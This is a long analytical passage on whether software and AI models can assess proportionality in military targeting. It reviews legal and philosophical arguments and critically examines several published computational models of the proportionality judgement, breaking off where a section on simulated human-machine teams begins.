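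Woodcock also objects to having a program do the weighing itself, because it works with quantities, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. She adds that the program has no life to lose, quoting Christof Heyns, who wrote as a United Nations rapporteur that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so cannot grasp what taking a life means.

Woodcock's objection does not depend on the program making mistakes. In her view, the law regulates how somebody reaches the decision as well as the result, so her objection would still apply to a program that agreed with experienced commanders in 99 cases out of 100. According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*, some witnesses before a House of Lords committee said that AI could not assess the context of combat and probably never would. That forecast could prove wrong as programs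 improve.

The best reply is that commanders also judge by comparison with earlier cases. The reasonable commander standard itself relies on training and experience. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) shares most of Woodcock's worries but wants armed forces to teach proportionality through comparisons with past strikes. Relying on past cases therefore can't disqualify a program. Commanders also receive recommendations from operations officers who want the strike to happen, and few people conclude that these commanders have stopped exercising judgement.

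But a commander can question the operations officer, which is impossible with a score alone. A language model can write out reasons, though it is hard to show that those reasons produced its recommendation. Woodcock's argument therefore seems strong against a program that gives only a verdict of "proportionate", but it is weaker against one that finds comparable past strikes and shows what the lawyers said about them at the time, without giving a verdict.

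She also has doubts about programs that only inform. Suppose a program that counts the civilians in the apartment building has learned from earlier operations to treat armed men of a certain age as fighters. It would leave these men out of the civilian count before the commander weighs anything. A man who carries a gun to protect a shop would then lose legal protection inside an intelligence product, where no legal adviser would think to look. Her doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), develops the point that practitioners may keep the power to decide while the software changes the choices in front of them.

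### Estimating without weighing

A common compromise is to let machines estimate the harm and leave the weighing to people. In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) gives a good argument that the two tasks can be separated. Different people can already perform different parts of the assessment. A commander can make a valid judgement from an analyst's reliable estimate without knowing how to calculate blast effects. If that knowledge were required, he points out, most of the lawyers and ethicists who write about proportionality would be unable to judge any case. He considers estimating collateral damage to be mostly physics, and even writers sceptical of autonomous weapons accept that software could do the basic version.

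In March 2023, the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) heard evidence from Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex. Hinds distinguished decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. She accepted that decision-support systems could give commanders a better picture of the situation under the right conditions, if users allow for automation bias. Under her distinction, a harm estimate counts as acceptable decision support. Lubell preferred to examine each function of a system rather than classify the whole system as autonomous or not. He warned that a definition limited to weapons would miss software that helps determine who becomes a target.

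The main weakness of the compromise, as Lubell's warning suggests, is that an estimate contains value judgements. For example, the figure of 8 expected deaths in the apartment building falls to 6 if the program leaves out two armed men whom nobody has identified. It rises to 10 if the program instead adds two elderly residents whom the staff expect to die within weeks from losing their home and medicines. The commander weighs a different number in each case, although the bomb and the building are the same.

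Defenders of the compromise can answer that people make these choices beforehand, for all cases at once, and that the software merely applies them. That is fair if the commander knows what the choices were. An estimate labelled "deaths within 24 hours, unidentified adults counted as civilians" is much more useful to the commander than the number alone. The label also shows what the number omits, which for some targets is more harm than it counts.

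### Indirect harm

Much of the harm from an attack on infrastructure reaches people far from the explosion. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms*, which the ICRC's blog published in March 2026, finds that the gravest consequences in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from the long disruption of connected services. A power cut stops water pumps and hospital equipment, and a telecommunications failure keeps people from reaching an ambulance. Geairon, an independent legal researcher, argues that the law already requires attackers to take such foreseeable effects into account. The experts in Quebec did not all agree on how far this duty extends.

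Her main example is an electrical substation that serves both a military site and a city. Without modelling, staff may know that a blackout would harm the hospital but have little idea how long it would last. Energy companies use software to predict how failures spread through a grid, and similar software could estimate how long the blackout would last and which areas it would affect.

In this invented example, a strike on the substation kills one person directly. If engineers restore power within two days, the hospital's generator lasts until then and nobody else dies. If repairs take two weeks, the generator runs out of fuel and 20 patients die. With a 30 per cent chance of the longer blackout, the expected number of indirect deaths is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The full estimate is therefore 7 deaths, but a program that counts only the people inside the blast area would report 1.

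The software also changes what a commander can claim not to have foreseen. Geairon argues that the legal rules stay the same but that decision-makers are expected to be more diligent. After a simulation has shown a two-week blackout, the staff can hardly say that its effects on the hospital were unforeseeable. This gives armies a reason not to buy the simulation, since without it they can still make that claim, unless a court decides that "everything feasible" includes acquiring such tools.

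Geairon also describes the dangers. In wartime, people improvise repairs, share generators and bring in supplies by informal routes that appear in no database. A model that lacks this information may produce a precise-looking figure that omits serious harm. Some harm is also hard to measure. Damage to a school next to a military target may end children's education for years and deprive the neighbourhood of a shelter, but a model built around deaths per strike will count neither. Her evidence for the benefits comes largely from civilian uses, since armed forces publish little about their own tools.

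Zając also insists that indirect deaths count. He thinks they pose few problems for autonomous weapons, because power plants and water works rarely move, and staff can load their locations into the weapon's memory with orders to avoid them. That would protect the substation, but a list of locations can't be used to estimate how much harm a strike on it would do this week, because that depends on how much fuel the hospital has at the time.

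### Do harm and advantage share a scale?

Even a complete estimate of the harm must still be weighed against the military advantage, and that is more than a technical problem. Occasionally both sides of the comparison are lives. Zając describes an American captain who was under fire with two wounded soldiers. After trying other methods, he fired missiles at a building that he knew held a mother and child and that probably also held Taliban fighters. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. If the two soldiers would otherwise have died, this ratio permits the captain's choice, but it would not if the building had held two mothers and four children.

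Such cases are rare. Destroying a tank today may save soldiers next week, but commanders can seldom say how many. A command post, a hill and a day's delay to an offensive have no obvious value in lives, and civilian harm isn't a single quantity either. Zając asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one, and how many lives saving Notre-Dame would be worth. He finds that plausible answers can differ by a factor of ten or more.

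Comparison is possible without a common unit. Zając thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. They can judge these extremes without being able to say where between them the harm becomes excessive. A matrix of ratings doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the staff then have to argue about whether 8 deaths count as "medium".

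Someone has to decide whether an attack may go ahead when it is unclear whether it is proportionate. The legal writers whom Zając follows hold that an attack violates the rule only if the harm clearly outweighs the advantage, so the attacker gets the benefit of the doubt. The philosopher Adil Haque argues that harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, so soldiers should refrain unless the attack is clearly proportionate. Data about past strikes can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the attacker or the residents should bear the risk of error. People have to make that choice, but a machine could then apply either rule.

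The human record on this comparison is not reassuring either. Different militaries gave the Quebec experts' colleagues radically different answers to one scenario, and Zając notes that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of moves they favour and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. Unlike machines, people understand what is at stake, can answer objections and can be held responsible. These are good reasons to leave the decision with them, but they are not evidence that people get the middle cases right. There is no agreed list of right answers for those cases, so a program trained on human decisions can be scored only on how closely it agrees with the people it copies.

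### Judging in advance

Zając concedes that no foreseeable autonomous weapon will perform the whole assessment, and asks whether humans can make the judgement for the weapon before they deploy it. He offers three ways to do this, all for ethical rather than strictly legal purposes.

The simplest option is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians to harm. He means most naval and almost all aerial targets, along with deserts, polar regions, jungles and fortified zones. Machines might extend this list because they are expendable. A robot can let the enemy shoot first, or move closer for a more precise shot, where a soldier could not reasonably take the risk. This option avoids having to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but it depends on the area being empty, and families fleeing a city may cross a zone that was empty the day before. It also doesn't help with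 targets where civilians are present, such as the apartment building.

A second option is a pre-judged strike on a specific target. A commander who understands the target's importance decides how much civilian harm would be excessive, and the weapon attacks only if its own estimate of that harm is within the limit. Zając compares this with a pilot who carries out a strike under conditions set by a general. The machine may follow the limit more reliably, since a pilot who wants the mission to succeed can be tempted to lower the estimate.

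In the apartment case, the commander might decide at noon that the command post justifies no more than 10 expected deaths. If the estimate rises to 13 in the evening, the weapon does not attack. But if the estimate stays at 8 and the group's senior officers leave at five o'clock, the weapon still attacks, because the limit is still 10 even though most of the military advantage has gone. To address this danger, Zając gives each judgement an expiry time that depends on the target. A railway line will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, whereas a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. The commander still has to predict how long the judgement will remain valid, often in the situations where events are least predictable.

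His third option covers targets that nobody has picked individually. Commanders would attach a "price tag" to a class of military equipment, such as tanks in one sector of the front, and revise it every few days. The tag is the highest number of expected civilian deaths that destroying one such target can justify. Because the weapon can't detect whether a particular tank is blocking a vital road, it assigns the tank only the general value of enemy equipment. Zając argues that this makes the weapon more cautious than a human crew would be.

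Several lawyers had already rejected the idea of setting such values. Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station at a given moment is worth. Zając answers that artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so every army relies on judgements that are at least slightly old. Louise Doswald-Beck objected that one cannot say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can defend a figure such as 241, but replies that if even rough limits were impossible, no human could assess proportionality either. Daniele Amoroso feared that set values would trivialise the judgement. Zając responds that doctors follow triage rules that others drafted calmly beforehand, and that few people would want each local physician to distribute vaccines by intuition.

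These replies work well against the claim that it is impossible to say how many civilian deaths a target is worth. A commander who accepts 4 deaths for one tank and refuses 6 for a similar one has already roughly decided this, even if nobody writes it down. The replies work less well against Amoroso. Triage rules serve the patients as a group, and each patient might accept them in advance, but the civilians near the tank gain nothing from the rule for attacking it and had no say in it. Zając also admits that his weapons would sometimes destroy abandoned tanks, which offers almost no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

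### One hundred strikes

Fixed limits on expected civilian deaths per target have another problem. Suppose the limit is 5 deaths per tank, and over a month the weapons find 100 tanks, each with 4 expected deaths nearby. Every strike passes, but the expected total is 400 deaths. The staff weighed civilian deaths against the destruction of a single tank, so nobody has assessed whether destroying 100 tanks would justify that total.

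The second judgement follows from the first only if destroying the hundredth tank is worth as much as destroying the first. Destroying the first 30 might stop an offensive, while the last 30 might belong to an army that is already withdrawing. The harm may not simply add up either, since a district that loses 400 people may also lose its doctors and the people who repair its water pipes.

The attacker also cannot call the total unforeseeable. If the deaths in a single strike vary around 4 with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3, and the strikes are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 3 × √100 = 30, so the total will usually fall between about 340 and 460. Any one strike may kill nobody or ten people, but the month's strikes will almost certainly kill hundreds. A shared error would be worse. If an outdated population table makes the program report 4 where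 the true expectation is 6, all 100 strikes pass the check despite exceeding the limit, and the expected total is 600.

Whether the law requires anyone to weigh the 400 deaths together may depend on whether the 100 strikes count as one attack. The rule refers to "an attack" and does not mention a series. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which Zając quotes, an attack carried out in a concerted manner in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". If the 100 strikes belong to one concerted attack, somebody must weigh all 400 deaths together. If they are separate strikes on whatever tanks happen to appear, the text clearly requires 100 assessments, but it may not require an assessment of the total. Whether a single standing instruction turns separate strikes into a concerted attack is unsettled.

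There is a good argument for treating these strikes as one. Each is justified by attrition, the gradual wearing down of the enemy, which is valuable for its cumulative effect. An army that counts the advantage across a month should count the harm across the same month. The attacker must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout its operations. Dorsey reads this duty, together with the duty to take precautions, as requiring staff to compare expected harm with actual harm and use the result in later decisions. Staff who did so would know the total harm, although the duty doesn't specify what total would be excessive.

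A cumulative limit would fix part of the problem. If the weapons had to stop after every 100 expected deaths, they would stop every 25 strikes, and a commander would have to judge whether the campaign still justified the harm. Zając's periodic revisions allow for such a rule, but they concern the value of the next target, so somebody would have to add it. A human would also have to answer the hardest question four times in the month, so price tags would save less of the time that made them attractive.

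### What numbers do to the people who use them

Dorsey's objection would apply even to a well-designed limit. She argues that numbers change how people understand the judgement, and she traces the habit of relying on them back to the Vietnam War. The US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, but they looked objective. People came to treat what they could measure as all that mattered, an error critics named after the defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

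Dorsey argues that the same tendency continued through the network-centric warfare of the 1990s, which linked sensors to commanders and weapons for speed, and through the counterterrorism campaigns after 2001. By then, American forces were using casualty thresholds and a damage-estimation program nicknamed "Bugsplat". She writes that the Pentagon had removed the thresholds from its doctrine by 2018, calling them ineffective, but that they still influence allied forces. In her view, AI speeds up and spreads a reliance on numbers that already existed.

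She draws on Gunneflo and Noll (2023), who see a cost-benefit way of thinking behind this development. This thinking turns the proportionality rule into an optimisation problem, in which the attacker seeks the most advantage for the least harm. They also explain why decision support differs from earlier inventions. When armies acquired aircraft or guided missiles, lawyers applied the old rule to the new weapon, and people did all the reasoning. Decision-support software takes part in that reasoning, so people can no longer judge independently of the software whether its use is lawful.

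Dorsey's most concrete mechanism is anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. If the threshold is 10 and the estimate for the apartment building is 8, the staff may proceed and have less reason to ask whether the late-morning strike would bring the figure down to 3. The number has then weakened the duty to take precautions, although nobody decided that it should. She also fears that commanders who repeatedly follow a program will lose the skill to judge without it. Her evidence for this comes from other fields, including a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support.

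Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, suggests that the wider concern is real. It draws on interviews with military practitioners and examines attempts to encode the legal notion of reasonableness in software and to increase users' trust with confidence scores.

Defenders of numbers can point out that leaving them out is also dangerous. A commander who hears only that harm will be "limited" may imagine two deaths where the analyst means twelve. Dorsey herself wants forces to measure the same kinds of harm before and after each strike, which they can hardly do without counting. Her criticism is therefore most persuasive when a number ends the discussion. Staff could reduce anchoring by presenting the whole range of 3 to 20, or by asking the commander to write down how much harm the target could justify before showing the estimate. Experiments are needed to test whether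 either method works under pressure.

### The case for consistency

Software might also improve the judgement. Daragh Murray, of Queen Mary University of London, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that an AI system can take in more information than a person and doesn't suffer from fatigue, adrenaline or a desire for revenge. He suggested that some tasks, such as recognising a tank or responding to an incoming rocket, might go better with a machine, but he didn't claim that AI should do everything. Lord Houghton, a former chief of the British defence staff, observed that many human decisions on the battlefield are flawed anyway.

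Zając also argues that a shared rule would be fairer, because armies make thousands of similar tactical decisions in a war and a family's safety shouldn't depend on which officer is on duty. Such a rule treats like cases alike, lawyers can inspect it before anyone is in danger, and staff can improve it by adding information about local infrastructure. A program could apply the rule for this purpose without making the decision. For example, it could show a commander who is about to accept 8 deaths that the same headquarters refused two comparable strikes last week. The commander would then have to explain the difference or reconsider.

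Hinds replied that Murray's argument lacked empirical evidence. She said it compares a bad human decision with a hypothetical good outcome from a machine, and that greater speed may leave people unable to stop an unlawful attack. Klonowska and Woodcock, in the Hague publication Stories of Purpose, advise against focusing too much on whether humans or machines perform better, because a program that performs well alone can still have unintended consequences once people use it. Consistency also carries a risk, because a shared rule that undervalues civilians affects every strike instead of only one officer's.

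Better information doesn't guarantee less harm either. Lubell told the committee that precision weapons had reduced the damage from individual strikes but had also made some strikes lawful that would previously have caused too much harm. The same could happen with better estimates. Suppose a force refuses 40 strikes because each would kill 12 civilians, and new software then finds a time and a weapon that reduce the figure to 4. If commanders approve all 40, 160 more civilians die than if they had launched none. Those deaths may be justified if the targets are important enough. But comparing harm per strike would show only the improvement, so anyone testing such software also needs to count how many strikes it leads commanders to approve.

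## Can the weighing be written as a computer model?

A rule that treats like cases alike must be written down before a lawyer can inspect it or a program can apply it. Clara Maathuis and her co-authors have tried to write such a rule in a long series of published models. Their programs are meant to do the weighing itself, taking ratings of the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage and returning a verdict of "proportional" or "disproportional".

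### Rules with blurred edges

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, so a program can apply rules containing words such as "low" and "high" to values in between. Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) used it in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* to build a model for cyber operations. They had interviewed forty commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States and taken part in two military exercises. One interviewee said that estimating military advantage rests on "the feeling of knowing the opponent", so they had little formal method to start from for that estimate.

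The model has three layers. The first estimates the effects of a cyberattack from 11 inputs, such as the strength of the target's defences and its connections to civilian systems. The second sorts these effects into military advantage, civilian harm and "military disadvantage", which means unintended effects on the attacker's own side, allies or neutral parties. To do the weighing, the last layer places harm and advantage on scales from 0 to 1, each divided into five overlapping ranges from "no" to "very high".

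"Low" harm runs from 0.19 to 0.43 with a peak at 0.31, and "medium" harm runs from 0.37 to 0.61 with a peak at 0.49. The degree to which a value belongs to a range falls steadily from 1 at the peak to 0 at the edges. A harm of 0.40 is "low" to the degree (0.43 − 0.40) / 0.12 = 0.25 and "medium" to the degree (0.40 − 0.37) / 0.12 = 0.25. The program applies the rules for both words and averages the results. Under one of the program's rules, an attack is disproportional if the advantage is low, the harm is high and both concern only objects.

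The overlap avoids a sudden jump between "low" and "medium", which suits a judgement without sharp boundaries. But somebody still has to write the rules, and the scales have no clear link to anything outside the model. For example, Maathuis and colleagues define "low" advantage as up to 25 per cent, but don't explain what this is a percentage of.

They evaluated the model in a one-day focus group in April 2019, organised by TNO and the Dutch defence ministry. Four military-technical experts judged two invented cases. In one, terrorists have sent a drone with 3 kilograms of explosive to kill a president speaking in the centre of the capital, and the attack to be judged uses malware to make the drone fly at random. Three experts called this attack disproportional and one called it proportional. In the other case, a cyberattack would shut down a civilian fuel pump so that a ship carrying chemical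 agents could not refuel, and all four experts found this proportional. The model's output matched the majority judgement in both cases.

Maathuis and colleagues describe the result as an accuracy of 75 per cent in the drone case and 100 per cent in the ship case, but these figures are the shares of experts who agreed with the model. With only two cases and two possible answers, random guessing would match the majority in both cases one time in four. The experts also supplied the model's input values, so the exercise tested only whether the rules combine ratings roughly as these four people do, not whether the ratings were accurate or the verdicts legally sound. The experts recommended repeating it with legal and political specialists.

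For the drone, they also proposed taking full control of it and landing it somewhere safe, or moving the president's speech. Either precaution might have made the weighing unnecessary, but a model that receives one planned attack and returns one verdict can't propose such alternatives.

### Probabilities and formulas

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors linked by conditional probabilities. A program uses it to update its estimate of one factor when it receives evidence about another. In *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2023), Maathuis and Chockalingam grouped the military, technical and socio-ethical factors that influence a commander's decision and built a Bayesian network from them. They demonstrated it on three cases drawn from real incidents and from scenarios in the literature. In *Tackling Uncertainty Through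 Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (2023), they built one network that outputs a simple verdict on proportionality and another that outputs degrees of proportionality.

The technique suits a judgement in which both the civilian harm and the military advantage are uncertain. Suppose the staff think there is a 70 per cent chance that harm in the apartment building will be "medium", which they would accept, and a 30 per cent chance that it will be "high", which they would not. A network can then calculate a 30 per cent chance that the strike is disproportional. That figure comes from uncertainty about how many people will die, which more surveillance can reduce. But a commander could misread it, because a network could also produce 30 per cent when the staff are unsure whether 8 deaths are too many, and surveillance won't help with that.

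In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), the lawyers Schmitt and Schauss wrote formulas for target confirmation, proportionality and precautions to show how the variables in a targeting decision depend on each other. They warned readers not to use the formulas to make the decision mechanically. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a weighting model by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers for military decision support. After working on this model, Woodcock argued against machine recommendations.

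### Learning from examples

A neuro-fuzzy model starts with fuzzy rules and then adjusts its ranges and weights, as a neural network does, until its answers fit a set of examples. Maathuis and Scharringa, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), trained four versions. Two gave a plain verdict, and two gave one of four grades, from proportional to "very highly disproportional". In each pair, only one version counted psychological harm to civilians.

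When the model gave a plain verdict, it was right in 72 per cent of cases if only physical harm counted and 64 per cent if psychological harm counted too. When it chose among four grades, it was right in 61 per cent of cases with physical harm alone and 68 per cent with both. Maathuis and Scharringa conclude that either a simple or an advanced view of proportionality works better than something in between. Four numbers seem too few to support that conclusion. They don't state how many examples they used or whether they tested the model on examples it had not seen in training. If there were about fifty examples, four of them would account for the whole difference between 72 and 64 per cent.

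If only physical harm counts, a program that always answered "proportional" would score 63 per cent on the expert rules that Maathuis used a year later. The neuro-fuzzy examples were probably somewhat different, because one published rule has a "very low" level of advantage that the later rules lack. Still, 72 per cent accuracy is a modest result if always answering "proportional" would score nearly as well on those examples.

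Agent-based modelling simulates many individual actors, each following its own rules, to see what they produce together. Maathuis, in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), calculates harm from the size and probability of each possible injury or loss, and advantage from the importance of each objective and the chance of achieving it. Two thresholds, α and β, then determine the verdict:

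proportional if advantage ≥ α × harm

disproportional if harm > β × advantage

Under these conditions, some attacks are neither proportional nor disproportional if β is greater than 1/α, and some are both if it is smaller. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 15 is not proportional, because 10 is less than 15, and not disproportional, because 15 is less than 2 × 10. Maathuis gives no values for the thresholds, although α determines how much harm a given advantage can justify. The formula also assumes that harm and advantage can be measured on the same scale, which is disputed.

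She ran the model with 1,000 agents, which judged scenarios with different levels of injury, death, damage and advantage. The agents judged 630 engagements proportional and 370 disproportional. She takes this split as evidence that the model can systematically distinguish acceptable engagements from excessive ones, but it can't show that, because a program that labelled 630 scenarios proportional at random would produce the same split.

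### The table of 54 cases

The 63 per cent share reappears in the clearest of the models, which Maathuis presents in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026). The model uses system dynamics to follow proportionality verdicts over time. System dynamics represents a system as stocks, which accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them, usually with feedback between the two.

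The model rates every attack on four factors. Civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible cases, and a table of expert rules assigns a verdict to each. For example, an attack with low injury, medium death, damage to objects and low advantage counts as disproportional.

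Maathuis uses two versions of the table, each with 54 cases. When injury means only physical injury, 34 cases are proportional and 20 are disproportional. When it also includes psychological harm, 30 are proportional and 24 are disproportional, so the proportional share falls from 63.0 to 55.6 per cent.

Counting the verdicts in the two tables gives this difference without running a simulation. At each step, the simulation draws one of the 54 cases, looks up its verdict and adds 1 to the stock of proportional or disproportional verdicts. If every case is equally likely, the long-run share of each verdict must match its share in the table. This probably explains the agent-based result too. If each of the 34 proportional and 20 disproportional cases is equally likely to be drawn, a thousand draws should give about 630 proportional verdicts, so the thresholds α and β may not have affected the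 result.

Some of the published results don't look like random draws. Maathuis reports disproportional shares of 37.0 and 44.4 per cent from a simulation of 100 steps. A single run of 100 steps can only produce whole percentages, but 20/54 and 24/54 round to 37.0 and 44.4 per cent. Her graph of accumulated verdicts rises to about 34 proportional verdicts at step 54 and then stays flat. If the random draws had continued, it would have kept rising, to about 63 at step 100. The program seems to have gone through the table once and stopped.

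She also varies the probability of high injury. As it rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the proportional share falls from about 80 to about 20 per cent without psychological harm, and from about 75 to about 15 per cent with it. These numbers are also in the table, where the first in each pair is the proportional share among the 36 cases with low or medium injury and the second is the share among the 18 cases with high injury. For any probability in between, the share is a weighted average of the two. Both shares fall by about 60 percentage points, although Maathuis describes the decline as steeper when psychological harm counts.

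### What the significance tests add

Maathuis tests the difference between the two versions for many combinations of injury and death probabilities and finds it statistically significant in nearly 48 per cent of them. The average difference is about 3.1 points, and a further test on it gives a p-value far below 10⁻³⁰. She takes these results as confirmation that the effect is robust.

A significance test asks whether a difference in a sample could be due to chance. If a researcher asked 100 officers for verdicts with psychological harm included and 100 others for verdicts without it, a test would be useful, because another 200 officers might answer differently. In the simulation, there is no wider population to learn about. The two tables are fixed and known to differ, and the only chance is the randomness that the simulation adds.

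The result of the test then depends on how many random draws the computer makes. With 100 draws from each table, a difference of 7.4 points gives a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 1.1, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 draws the z-score rises to about 3.4, and with 10,000 to about 10.7, although the tables and the evidence for them are unchanged. Testing more combinations of probabilities inflates the result of the second test in the same way, because every combination reuses the same two tables.

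The tests therefore provide no evidence beyond the count of 34 against 30. They can't show that commanders would judge more strictly if they considered psychological harm, or that the experts behind the rules were right to do so.

### Two oddities in the model

Maathuis writes that higher injury, death, object damage *or military advantage* pushes the model's verdict towards disproportional. Under the law, a greater advantage can justify more harm, so it should push the verdict the other way. The statement is probably a slip in the description of the model, since the agent-based paper contains a rule in which high advantage makes an attack with low injury, low death and some object damage proportional. But the system dynamics paper doesn't print the 54 rules, so a reader can't check whether they contain the same mistake.

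The other oddity is that the abstract mentions feedback loops, but according to the design section, the base model has no feedback from its accumulated verdicts to its inputs. Drawing a thousand disproportional cases therefore has no effect on the next case. Without this feedback, the model uses little of system dynamics beyond a running count.

Feedback could be valuable here, for example by using a stock of expected deaths to enforce a cumulative limit on the hundred tank strikes. Maathuis's stocks hold verdicts instead of deaths, so a hundred proportional strikes with 4 expected deaths each look the same as a hundred with none. She suggests later versions should let accumulated disproportional verdicts change the thresholds for future decisions, which would at least connect the results to the inputs.

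### Psychological harm

The law prohibits excessive "injury to civilians" without specifying whether this includes mental injury, and the experts in Quebec did not settle the matter. Maathuis and colleagues handled the dispute by describing two versions of the fuzzy-logic model. The "operational" version includes psychological effects and effects on privacy, trust and reputation, all of which the "legal" version leaves out. They evaluated only the operational version.

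The system dynamics model makes a less convincing change. It replaces the physical injury rating with one that covers both physical and psychological injury, with the same three levels. The ratings are as likely to be low, medium or high as before, but the verdicts for some of the same ratings are stricter. "Medium" must therefore mean different things in the two tables, and Maathuis defines neither meaning. One would expect psychological harm to raise some ratings instead. If the residents who survive a strike on the apartment building are deeply traumatised, for example, the staff might change the injury rating from medium to high and then look up the case for high injury.

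A separate rating for psychological harm would be clearer. With three levels, it would increase the number of cases experts have to judge from 54 to 162, but anyone could then see whether severe trauma changes the verdict when physical injury stays the same.

The drop of 7.4 points also doesn't predict how many real strikes would receive a different verdict. The model treats all 54 cases as equally common, but in a real war some occur more often than others. If exactly four verdicts differ between the tables, the effect on a real campaign equals the share of its strikes that fall into those four cases. That share could be zero in one campaign and a third in another.

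Even the 7.4-point difference is uncertain. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) reports the same 34 proportional cases for physical harm, but 32 instead of 30 when psychological harm counts. That would halve the difference to 2/54, or 3.7 points. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. At least two verdicts must have changed between them, and this affects the conclusion more than more simulation would.

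### Learning the table by heart

In Q-learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns how valuable each action is in each situation. In Maathuis's version, the situations are the 54 cases and the actions are the two verdicts. The program gains 10 points if its verdict matches the expert rule and loses 10 otherwise. After training, it reproduced all 54 verdicts in both versions of the table, which she reports as an accuracy of 100 per cent.

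Researchers normally use Q-learning when an action affects what happens next, as a move does in chess. Here, the computer draws the next case at random, regardless of the program's verdict. The expected future reward is therefore the same for both verdicts, and they differ only in the immediate reward, by 20 points. The program has to learn which of the two verdicts earns the reward in each of 54 cases. Since the evaluation uses the same cases as the training, one would expect a working program to get a perfect score.

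A genetic algorithm creates many candidate solutions, then keeps and recombines the better ones and makes small random changes over many generations. In *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), Maathuis represents each candidate as a string of 54 verdicts and scores it by how many match the expert table. With physical harm alone, the best candidate matched all 54 by generation 120. With psychological harm, the best candidate matched only 52 by generation 250.

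Maathuis attributes the slower search to the greater complexity of the rules that include psychological harm. This can't be right if the algorithm works as she describes it. Each correct verdict adds one point, regardless of the other 53, and the algorithm has no information about what a case means, so changing which verdicts are correct doesn't make the search harder or easier. She reports that the settings were unchanged, so the difference in speed must come from chance or from something she doesn't mention.

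The scoring function already contains the expert table, so a programmer could get a perfect score much faster by copying the table's 54 verdicts instead of searching.

Learning would be more useful if the table were incomplete and the program had to fill the gaps. Suppose experts judge 44 cases and leave out 10. A neuro-fuzzy model could estimate the missing verdicts from similar cases. Maathuis's Q-learning program would receive no reward for them, so both possible verdicts would keep their starting value of zero. In the genetic algorithm, the missing verdicts would not affect the score and would end up essentially random. Neither the Q-learning program nor the genetic algorithm can generalise to new situations, a failing Maathuis criticises in earlier systems. In both papers she proposes neural networks as a next step, and these could help.

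### What agreement with the experts can show

A perfect match shows that a program applies a given set of rules faithfully, which has some value. If an armed force wrote its policy as a table of 54 verdicts, a computer could check it for contradictions by comparing the 135 pairs of cases that differ by a single step in one rating. In each pair, more harm should never turn a disproportional attack into a proportional one, and more advantage should never do the reverse. This check would quickly show whether the odd statement about military advantage is only a slip. It needs no machine learning, but somebody would have to publish the table.

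Agreement can't show that the rules are right, and there is little public information about where they came from. The system dynamics paper calls them expert rules but doesn't state how many experts took part, their backgrounds or how Maathuis obtained their verdicts. The Q-learning paper bases its data on a 2018 paper about a computational ontology (a formal vocabulary) for cyber operations. The genetic algorithm paper refers to a 2018 paper on the effects of cyber warfare and a 2022 paper on responsible AI. Maathuis lists calibration against past engagements and further work with experts as future steps.

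The number of experts who agree on a verdict matters, but a table of majority verdicts doesn't show it. If ten experts out of ten call one case disproportional and six out of ten say the same about another, both cases get the same entry, though a commander should treat them very differently. In the focus group on the fuzzy-logic model, one expert in four rejected the majority verdict on the drone, and a table would have recorded only "disproportional". Publishing the votes for each case would give the commander more information than reproducing the majority's answers more accurately.

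Staff also make much of the judgement before they consult the table. If they define "medium" as 5 to 15 deaths, the range of 3 to 20 for the apartment building includes all three levels, and the verdict may depend on which number they enter. A rise from 8 to 13 expected deaths would not change the verdict, because both are "medium". The table also omits the option of waiting until late morning, so staff who follow it might approve this evening's strike even if waiting were feasible and would save most of the residents.

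A more powerful technique would not solve these problems. If a large language model gave all 54 verdicts correctly, that too would show only that its answers match the table, possibly for reasons nobody can inspect. To learn whether a model helps with real assessments, researchers would have to test it on cases its makers had not seen, with the uncertainty left in, and compare its answers with those of several independent experts who had to explain theirs.

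## How does a simulated team behave when it assesses proportionality?

The models of the proportionality judgement leave out the people who use them. In a real planning cell, an overloaded analyst may enter the wrong rating, and a commander who has lost confidence in a program may ignore a good estimate. Maathuis and Cools tried to represent the team as well as the judgement. In their simulation, published in October 2025, one simulated person and one program plan an attack, assess its proportionality and learn from each other, which the researchers call co-learning. No real people took part, so the results come entirely from the equations and starting values the researchers chose.

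### Six quantities and five loops

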